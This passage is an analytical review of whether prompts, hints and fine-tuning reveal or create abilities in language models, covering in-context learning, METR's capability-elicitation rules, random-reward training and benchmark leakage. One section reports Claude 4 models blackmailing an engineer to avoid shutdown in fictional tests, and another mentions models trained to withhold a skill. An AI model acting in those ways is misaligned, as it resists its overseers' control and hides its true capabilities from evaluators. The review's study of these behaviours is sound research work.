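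If the copy that received hints does better, the hints had a lasting effect, but the copy could have kept either a new method or a reminder of one it already had. The tester can check a memory file by opening it, while long-term weights are much harder to read. In a memory file, a note such as "continue the series, don't describe it" is a reminder about the task, whereas one that explains how to use the gaps contains a method.

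## What happens when language models are given graded help in the prompt?

Worked examples in the prompt let a language model solve many problems it fails without them, but they also make it fail some it would otherwise solve. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, measured both effects question by question, using Vygotsky's zone as their framework. They tested eight versions of Meta's Llama, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on two sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and EZStance asks whether a short text is for, against or neutral towards something.

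### Three zones for each model

Each model first answered every question alone, from a prompt with hardly any instructions, and then again with eight worked examples before the question. This sorted the questions into those the model solved alone, those it solved only with examples, and those it solved in neither case. Cui and Sachan call the second group the model's zone of proximal development.

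The size of that group depends on which eight examples the model gets, so the researchers searched for the best ones for each question. They collected candidates that resembled the question or its correct answer, and added some dissimilar ones at random. A program then built the set one example at a time, always adding the one that made the known correct answer most likely.

With these examples, an 8-billion-parameter model came close to two 70-billion-parameter models on the mathematics problems. A more ordinary method, which picks examples only by their similarity to the question, scored about 20 points lower on average across the two sets.

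The ordinary method also made models fail some questions that they had solved alone, which in the worst cases lost a model 14 points on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance. For one of the largest models, the losses outweighed the gains. A tester who looks only at total scores could miss these losses. If examples lead a model to solve 20 more questions out of 100 but fail 14 that it had solved alone, the score rises by only six points. The three zones don't show the losses either, because they count the newly failed questions as solved alone.

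The zones differed between models. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of questions in both models' zones by the size of the smaller zone. A value of 1 means that the smaller zone lies entirely inside the larger one. These are the averages:

| Zone | Overlap on GSM8K | Overlap on EZStance |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Solved only with examples | 0.58 | 0.58 |
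| Solved in neither case | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Cui and Sachan conclude that models largely agree on what they can solve alone, but that each has its own zone of proximal development. The second claim is probably right, but the table is weaker evidence for the contrast than it looks, because large sets of questions overlap by chance. If one model solves 80% of the questions alone, it should solve about 80% of those that any other model solves alone, even if their successes are unrelated. An overlap of 0.84 would then be close to chance. If the larger of two zones of proximal development covered only 30% of the questions, an overlap of 0.58 would be nearly twice what chance predicts.

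They also tried to predict the zones with item response theory, the method that puts ability and difficulty on one scale:

P(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g × θᶜ·αᶜ)

σ converts any number into a probability, and d is the question's difficulty. The term θ·α describes how well the model's skills match what the question requires, and θᶜ·αᶜ describes how much the model gains from examples on that question. g is 1 when the prompt contains examples and 0 when it doesn't. Embretson's model of the Air Force recruits also added a term for the response to training, but it gave each recruit one modifiability for a whole test after training, whereas here the gain can differ from question to question.

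A small neural network estimates the question's properties from its text, so the method also works for new questions. Given a random question that the model got right with examples and a random one that it got wrong, the method ranked the first higher 82% of the time on GSM8K and 66% of the time on EZStance. Guessing would give 50%. The method ignores which examples were in the prompt, so its worse result on EZStance suggests that the choice of examples mattered more there.

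A user could use a forecast like this to decide when to leave the examples out. For six of the eight models, using examples only on selected GSM8K questions gave equal or better accuracy with shorter prompts. However, the researchers tried 99 values for each of two cut-offs, or 9,801 combinations, and highlighted the successful ones, so luck may have contributed to this result.

### Examples chosen with the answer in hand

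The search for the best examples used the correct answers, so in some of the successes the examples may have steered the model toward the correct answer. The risk is greatest on EZStance, which has only three possible answers. The search included some candidates because their answers resembled the correct one, which on this task mostly means they had the same label. For a text correctly labelled "against", the search could therefore select eight examples labelled "against".

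A model that ignored the text and repeated the most common label in its prompt would score 100% if that label were always the right answer. Every question it had failed alone would then count as part of its zone of proximal development. An examiner who pointed to the right option on a pupil's answer sheet would get much the same result. The real models were surely not this bad, but we can't tell from this measure how much of their improvement came from copying the most common label.

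Steering is less of a worry on GSM8K, where the answer is a worked solution that ends in a number. An example with a similar answer probably shows similar steps with different numbers, which is closer to teaching. But the program chose the example by checking it against the solution, which is impossible for an unsolved problem.

Cui and Sachan describe their zones as a lower bound, because better examples might exist. That is true if the zone means every question a model answers correctly under some prompt, but not if it means the questions a model can work out from examples, since some of the questions it answered correctly may not be ones it can work out that way.

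With a frozen model, it is fairly easy to check whether the examples alone are determining the answer. The tester can repeat the search for a wrong answer, finding the eight examples that make "for" most likely when the text is clearly against. If the model switches to the wrong label as readily as to the right one, the examples are determining the answer. If the right label is much easier to produce, the answer also depends on what the model learned in training.

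### Does help today predict learning tomorrow?

Vygotsky predicted that children will soon do alone what they can now do with help. A frozen model cannot fulfil this prediction, but a model that is trained further might. Cui and Sachan fine-tuned one of their models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on GSM8K problems and recorded its training loss on each, which falls as the model gives the correct solution a higher probability. Over five passes through the problems, the average loss was lowest for those the model had solved alone, higher for those it had solved only with examples, and highest for those it had not solved either way.

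They conclude that problems within the zone are easier to learn than problems beyond it. This is the closest analogue to Vygotsky's prediction, but average loss depends on both how fast the model learns and where it started. Suppose the loss on one problem starts at 0.8 and halves on each pass, to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, while the loss on another starts at 1.6 and also halves on each pass. The averages are 0.31 and 0.62, so the second problem looks twice as hard to learn, although the model improved at the same rate on both. Problems that a model fails even with the best examples probably start with a higher loss, so some of the reported difference would appear even if the model learned every problem equally fast.

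The loss is also measured on the training problems, which a model can partly memorize, while Vygotsky's prediction is about solving similar problems without help. To test it, a researcher would train copies of the model on problems from each of the two failed zones and then give all the copies new problems without examples.

A second experiment comes closer to this. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on problems either in random order or ordered by how much examples were predicted to help the model solve them. The model usually learned faster and did better on other problems with the predicted order. That makes the zone useful for planning lessons, as Vygotsky hoped. But both orders eventually covered the same material, so the experiment tested the effect of order and doesn't show which problems the model would later solve alone.

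### Hints written for people

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, collected riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where hobbyists set them for one another. Some setters had added hints, which were meant for human solvers. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same puzzles with and without the hints.

| | Solved with hints | Solved without hints |
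|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 38 puzzles | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 40 puzzles | 50.0% | 35.0% |

The differences were four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of them came from puzzles with at least two hints, and one hint made hardly any difference on average.

To see how much scores vary by luck, Sharma and colleagues also ran about 210 puzzles without hints twice, with identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but about one puzzle in ten changed result, with 9 to 13 going from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. At that rate, luck would change about four results in a set of 40, so a difference of two puzzles between the runs would be unsurprising and a difference of four possible. The evidence that hints helped is therefore fairly good for Claude Opus 5.5 and weaker for GPT-6.1 Sol.

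Even very capable models can evidently benefit from hints, but the study couldn't measure how much help each puzzle required because the models saw either all of the hints or none. To get a score like Ana's or Ben's, a tester would start a new conversation for each level of help and find the first level at which the model reliably succeeds. The tester would also need to read the hints, since one that rules out a misreading and one that gives away half the solution would each count as a single hint.

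### Models and people on nested sentences

In Lampinen's experiment, models caught up with people who had received training once the prompt included a few examples. The task used sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". To choose "holds" and not "hold", a reader has to connect the verb to "man". Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that Lakretz and colleagues had first tested seven early models, including five versions of GPT-2. The models were nearly perfect when the noun and its verb were next to each other, but did worse than chance when three words such as "near the cabinet" came between them.

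In 2024 Lampinen tested two versions of a later model, Chinchilla, with two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version (7 billion weights) did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version (70 billion weights) did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. Lappin reports that Lampinen observed that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received.

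Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the difference between the two studies. They do explain the improvement from two examples to eight, because that comparison used the same models. Two sentences are also very unlikely to have taught a model how English verbs agree with their subjects. Most likely, the model had learned this in training and the examples showed it what kind of sentence to continue, so this is a good case of help revealing an ability.

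Newer models no longer need examples of such sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports a test with questions about doubly nested sentences, such as "Who did the student like?" for "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." The prompts contained examples of how to answer, but deliberately none with this structure. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.3% for people.

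This time the people were at a disadvantage, because they saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and then had five seconds to answer, whereas the models had the whole sentence in their prompt. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people's scores dropped significantly when they couldn't reread a statement after seeing the question, and an older open model then outperformed them. So although the 98% shows that the models can handle double nesting, we can't conclude from the 32.3% that people can't.

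Models can also benefit from more time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people struggle with nested sentences because their time and memory are limited, and that there is no reason to think more of either would change what models do. Later results count against the second claim. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with up to six levels of nesting. On the hardest questions about the most deeply nested sentences that made sense, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.0% when it answered directly and 58.8% when it reasoned in writing first.

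The extra reasoning gave the model no new information about the sentence. More reasoning doesn't help every model, however. Amouyal and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5's average across seven kinds of difficult sentence by about 24 points but lowered the average of the smallest model they tested this way by about 26. A tester who gives every model the same amount of reasoning may therefore underestimate what some of them can do.

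### When the format of the test hides an ability

Psychologists know that children often fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Babies of six to nine months, for example, can look towards an object that somebody names long before they can say the word. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights to see whether a task's extra demands also matter most for the least capable models.

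One of their comparisons tested in two ways whether a model could predict the last word of a passage. In the demanding version, the prompt asked which word was most likely to come next. In the simpler version, the researchers gave the model only the passage and measured the probability it assigned to the correct word. The demanding version also required the model to understand a question about prediction.

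Models generally did better on the simpler version, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The same was true when models judged which of two sentences was grammatical and when they completed patterns of digits. In a fourth task, with trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested one model on word prediction and digit patterns at ten points during its training. The simpler versions showed its abilities earlier in training.

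Guessing could produce part of this pattern. For the digit patterns and trick questions, models had to write the answer in the demanding version and choose it from a list in the simpler one. Suppose a strong model knows 80% of the answers and a weak one 10%, and each guesses between two options when it doesn't know. The strong model scores 80% when writing and 90% when choosing, while the weak one scores 10% and 55%. The weak model has a much larger gap even though its written score reflected everything it knew. This objection doesn't apply to word prediction, where the researchers compared probabilities of the same word and where the statistical evidence was strongest.

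Hu and Frank used models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so their results are now mostly of historical interest as a description of what models find difficult. But a poor format can still hide what the newest models know. In *Puzzling-Bench*, a strict comparison with the reference answer accepted only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues finally counted as correct, depending on the model. They needed a second language model to recognize correct answers that were worded differently. When a reply lacked the required answer line, their program also asked the tested model once more for a single answer. Like a school examiner asking for a final answer, this request gave no hint about the puzzle.

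### Learning from experience

Help can also come from a model's own earlier attempts. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 play games, reflect on the results and write a strategy, then put that strategy into the prompt for later games. Scores rose by 4% to 6% in Twenty Questions, where the player must identify one of 157 words, and by 10% to 25% in a game about finding the player with a different secret word.

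In the second result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 25% improvement amounts to only one more win in 32 test games, five instead of four. A strategy written by people raised its wins to 11, so the model could evidently use a good strategy that it had not worked out from its own experience. This resembles Vygotsky's distinction between what a learner can work out alone and what the learner can do with advice from someone more capable.

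Eight students also played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all of them finished with a better cumulative score than Claude, which made the best use of its experience among the three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn faster. Some students visibly improved after a single game, but a better cumulative score can also reflect greater skill from the start. The students could also remember their earlier games, while the models had to rely on written strategies.

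Two early reasoning models gained nothing from their own strategies. DeepSeek-R1's developers had already reported that worked examples made it perform worse, and advised users to just describe the problem. These results are a reason not to assume that more help in the prompt is always better, though they don't show how current models compare with people.

### How much help is enough?

Before an American school team decides that a child has a learning disability, it has to consider whether the child received appropriate instruction. People who test models for dangerous abilities need a similar rule. If they give up too soon, they may declare a model harmless when better prompts or tools would have brought out a dangerous ability.

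The most detailed rule comes from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its guidelines begin with basic help: fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and letting it reason in writing and run commands on a computer. The evaluators then try a set of practice tasks and sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

- A failure is spurious if a simple fix would work on nearly every task. The model might refuse, wait for permission that nobody will give, or receive a prompt that a bug has cut short.
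- A failure is real if there is no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- A failure is a tradeoff if the fix for one task could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

The evaluators keep improving the help until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They must also address all the major causes of failure, but can stop after the five most important if new ones keep appearing. Then they run a separate set of test tasks, where they again correct spurious failures but leave the real ones as failures.

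METR treats a failure caused by a missing fact, such as today's date, as spurious if the same text added to every prompt would supply the fact. If a task needs its own hint, the failure is real. By this standard, a model that describes a number series instead of continuing it has failed spuriously, because adding "give the next number" would fix this every time. If the model needs to be told "look at the gaps", the failure is real. The distinction depends on what the help contains, which is also the best evidence of whether help reveals an ability or builds one. But METR doesn't use the distinction to separate existing abilities from new ones. Its basic fine-tuning may well build new skills, and the guidelines count these because the aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work.

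The rule gives evaluators a lot of freedom. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 test tasks, fails 35 for spurious reasons and really fails the other 35. Evaluators may count the spurious failures as successes, which raises the total to 65. They may instead fix the problem and run those tasks again. If the model then succeeds as often as it did on the other 65 tasks, it completes about 16 more, for a total of 46. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is. That is usually the better mistake in a safety test, but in a school it would leave children without help they need.

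At the end of an evaluation, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. This is stricter than the American rule for schools, which sets no standard for how good the teaching must have been. It is also easier to check, because a second team can start again with the same model but not with a child who has already been taught to read. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from 2026, reports a check of this kind. METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and found no significant difference. The post's writers had suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the tool.

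When to stop is still a matter of judgment. A cutoff of five causes of failure is as arbitrary as a cutoff at the 15th percentile in reading. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method. It also expected AI companies to have much better supporting software than the versions it provided, so an outside team could follow every step and still give a model too little help.

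By 2026 evaluators had a different problem because the best models no longer failed often enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that these models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. METR summarizes its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its likely range was 60. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The same ceiling effect spoils gain scores for pupils who start with nine out of ten. Better prompts cannot solve this problem, because finding the limit of what a model can do with help requires tasks that it still fails.

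## When fine-tuning raises a model's score, was the ability already there?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas a hint works only while it is in the prompt. This raises the psychologists' problem again, since a model may score higher after fine-tuning because it learned a method or only because it stopped misreading the task.

A model's tester has an advantage over Ana's examiner, because a developer can keep a copy of the weights from before the training. The examiner can't compare Ana with an identical Ana who missed the lesson. If the earlier copy can do the task with a better prompt or a few more attempts, the training probably revealed an ability the model already had.

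### What can the untrained copy do?

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. In mathematics, a program usually rewards each correct final answer.

The comparison is misleading if the tester makes less effort with the untrained copy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The untrained copy did much worse when problems were formatted as a chat, which its earlier training had not included, than when they were in plain text. Reinforcement learning seemed to improve the model a lot, but mostly brought it up to the level the untrained copy had already reached with plain text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several papers' scores for untrained models with official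 or standardized scores, and found some of the papers' scores too low. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

Giving the copy many attempts is another way to look for a hidden ability. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the training may have made a rare success common without adding anything new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which untrained models caught up with their trained versions when both had enough attempts. But some of these successes may be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts.

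Zhang and colleagues also combined the original and trained versions of a model. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% per attempt. Then they had the original version write solutions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but used the trained version's choice whenever the two ranked different tokens first. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from training.

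These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, and the trained version made about 250 choices in each. A tutor who intervened 250 times in one solution could supply every important step, so we can't conclude that the untrained copy could do nearly everything by itself.

A simpler change gives better evidence. The trained version usually began its solutions with "Alright", so the researchers made the untrained copy start with that word and write the rest itself. The word contains nothing about mathematics, but adding it raised accuracy to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the total improvement. That third must have come from something the untrained copy could already do. The experiment doesn't show whether the later choices were further reminders or real steps in the mathematics.

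### Giving every model the same training

Two different models are harder to compare because one developer may have prepared its model better for the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) addressed this by giving all the models the same preparation. They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. Before this preparation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

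The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer ones no longer had a statistically significant lead. Differences between model families disappeared too. The older Pythia models had all done no better than chance before the fine-tuning, but afterwards they did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models trained with the same amount of computing power.

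Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether preparation alone could produce such a gap by comparing the older models with fine-tuned versions of the same models. The fine-tuned versions led by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both sets further, the gap closed.

MMLU usually lists four lettered answers and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead measured which answer had the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models had no significant lead, even without fine-tuning. On two other tests where old and new models had been level, rewriting the questions with lettered answers put the newer models well ahead. The older models therefore probably had about as much knowledge but were worse at choosing letters, which in Messick's terms means the fine-tuning removed an obstacle.

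The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because there was no similar change of format and 600,000 examples could easily have taught the older models some mathematics. If two schools each spent a month on number series, both might average nine even if only one had known the method beforehand. Equal scores after equal training show that the models can get equally far with that training, but not that they started with the same abilities.

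### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Training that carries no information about how to solve problems should not be able to create a new ability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to this kind of training in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

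Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Why they have any effect is less obvious, since random increases and decreases in a token's probability ought to cancel out. Shao and colleagues think the effect comes from the algorithm's safety limit on how much that probability can change at once.

If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 50% has a lower limit of 40% and an upper limit of 60%. Above 60%, the algorithm ignores further pushes up but not pushes down, and below 40% it does the opposite, so the probability tends to return to where it was. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies. On balance this pushes the token's probability up, so the model does more of what it already did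 most of the time.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it had no way to run the code. After training with random rewards, it did so in about 95%. Answers with code were correct much more often than those without. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points, which was most of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence made Llama models much worse, and random rewards generally did little for Llama or for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

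This looks like a clear case of help revealing an ability. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues say such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

### Had the model already seen the answers?

Wu and colleagues accept that the random rewards brought out something already in the weights, but they think it was largely memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set, so the MATH-500 problems had evidently leaked into its earlier training.

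Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. Rewards for accurate answers improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains. The researchers conclude that leakage rather than mathematical strength explains the earlier result.

The leak is well established, but this conclusion goes too far. A habit of writing code may help with school mathematics but do little for ten-step sums with long decimals, so random rewards might have improved scores less on the new problems even without a leak. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which memorized answers would not explain. However, random and other uninformative rewards changed its score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data. Both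 the habit and the leak probably contributed to the gains.

Later work has not settled how much each matters. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internal workings and supports the view that this kind of training can activate memorized data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of the safety limit and suggests that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers can be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

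The most informative newer experiments are by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo 2 because its developers have published versions saved at many points during its training, and they generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. These are the average changes at three of those points:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Rewards for correct answers | Random rewards |
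|---|---|---|
| Early in its basic training | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of its basic training | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Soon after a switch to more selective training data | Large gains | +26.8 points |

The version from the end of basic training had solved only 2.5% of the problems. Random rewards did little for it, so the information about which answers were right must have mattered. But the accurate rewards only marked final answers, with no explanation of a method, and they had barely improved the early version. By the end of basic training the model was apparently ready to learn from them, which is close to what Vygotsky claimed about a child who succeeds after a demonstration.

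Mao and colleagues found a counterpart to Vygotsky's two children with the same mental age. Two saved versions both solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. The researchers use the term "reachability" for how far a model can get from its present state with a specified kind and amount of training.

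In another experiment they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, a version of the model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. Training on random tokens can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the instruction must have brought out something that the training then strengthened.

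Picking the best run, however, requires scoring the runs against correct answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. Averaging across runs avoids this problem, but the average gains are much smaller. Of the twelve versions tested from the later stage of training, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and some got worse. A failure to improve under random rewards is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent.

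### Hints during training but not in the test

After helping a child, psychologists often test the child alone. A frozen model returns to its old score without the help, but the same test is informative after fine-tuning. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used it in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* to study problems that were too hard for a model to learn from.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues had the model write a hint for each problem in advance, working from the correct answer. The hint was meant to name the knowledge required without giving away the solution. If all eight attempts at a problem failed, the model tried eight more times, with the hint in seven of those attempts. The final tests had no hints.

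These are the average scores on six tests, mostly of mathematics and science:

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With its own hints in training | With a stronger model's hints in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| OctoThinker (3 billion) | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |

The gains are small, but they remain when the help is removed and apply to new problems. This is closer to Vygotsky's prediction than Cui and Sachan's finding that a model fitted its training problems better if it could already solve them when shown examples. The more of the answer a hint revealed, the worse the model did afterwards, and stating the answer outright did the most harm. When the answer was stated, the model could earn rewards by repeating it, which was useless in the test.

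Chen and colleagues tested whether training with hints had added new ability by giving Llama 1,024 attempts at each problem. On 250 questions about dates, the untrained copy solved 85.4% at least once, and the version trained with its own hints solved 94.0%, about 21 more questions. On 198 difficult science questions, the share solved at least once rose from 67.2% to 69.7%, only five more questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought little or no improvement on this measure.

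The result for dates is fairly good evidence that the training added something, but not proof. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so the hints may have turned an extremely rare success into an occasional one. The model also wrote the hints itself, so it must already have had some of the relevant knowledge, at least once it had seen the answer.

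### Better conduct on the test, but not elsewhere

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a transfer test from Anthropic, though it tests conduct rather than skill. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted to change this behavior, but a model that stops blackmailing people in a test may still be as capable of writing a threatening letter as before.

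Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its bad behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

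The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing a dilemma. These conversations looked much less like the test than the larger set did, but they improved the test score as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best in a broader assessment.

In the terms used for Ana's lesson, the direct training was like teaching number series to a pupil who then can't do letter series. The test score alone would not have shown this and would have made the remaining problem harder to notice. But transfer doesn't show whether the good conduct was already there. Bad behaviour was more common when the model in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that earlier training had taught good conduct but tied it too closely to that name. The advice may have extended an existing disposition, built a new one, or done both.

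Earlier training can also change what a model learns from a lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, and a tester who knew only the content of the final training could not have predicted which values a model would have.

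### Where a rare success becomes an ability

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. Someone who gave the untrained model 1,000 attempts would probably see at least one success and conclude that the ability was already there. With 20 steps, the untrained model would succeed about once in a million attempts and the trained model 36% of the time. The same tester would now conclude that training had created the ability, even though it had raised the success rate on each step from 50% to 95% in both cases.

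*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by making simple skills reliable enough to combine. It also describes the opposing view, that a model gets no reward for a solution it never produces, so training can only strengthen solutions it could already find. Both can be right about the same model, because before training it could do the individual steps but could not reliably get through all 20. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results fit this description. Qwen was already good at single steps, and after training with accurate rewards it did better on multi-step problems than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained copy.

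No single test can settle whether an ability was already there. The result of testing the model before fine-tuning can depend on how many attempts and how much prompting researchers allow. Training with random rewards can bring out a leaked answer as easily as a method. Transfer to new problems doesn't show when the model learned a method, because a method can transfer whether the model learned it before or during fine-tuning. Researchers can still check how well these tests work by trying them on models deliberately trained to withhold a skill, because they already know those models have it.

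The tests can rule out more when used together. If a model improves on freshly made problems after training that contained no method, and its untrained copy solves the same kind of problem after a change of wording, it is hard to argue that the training built the ability. If the untrained copy fails even with good prompts and thousands of attempts, and only training that explains the method helps, the training very probably built the ability. Many real cases fall between these two, such as the version of OLMo 2 that rose from 2.5% to over 80% once its rewards depended on correct answers.
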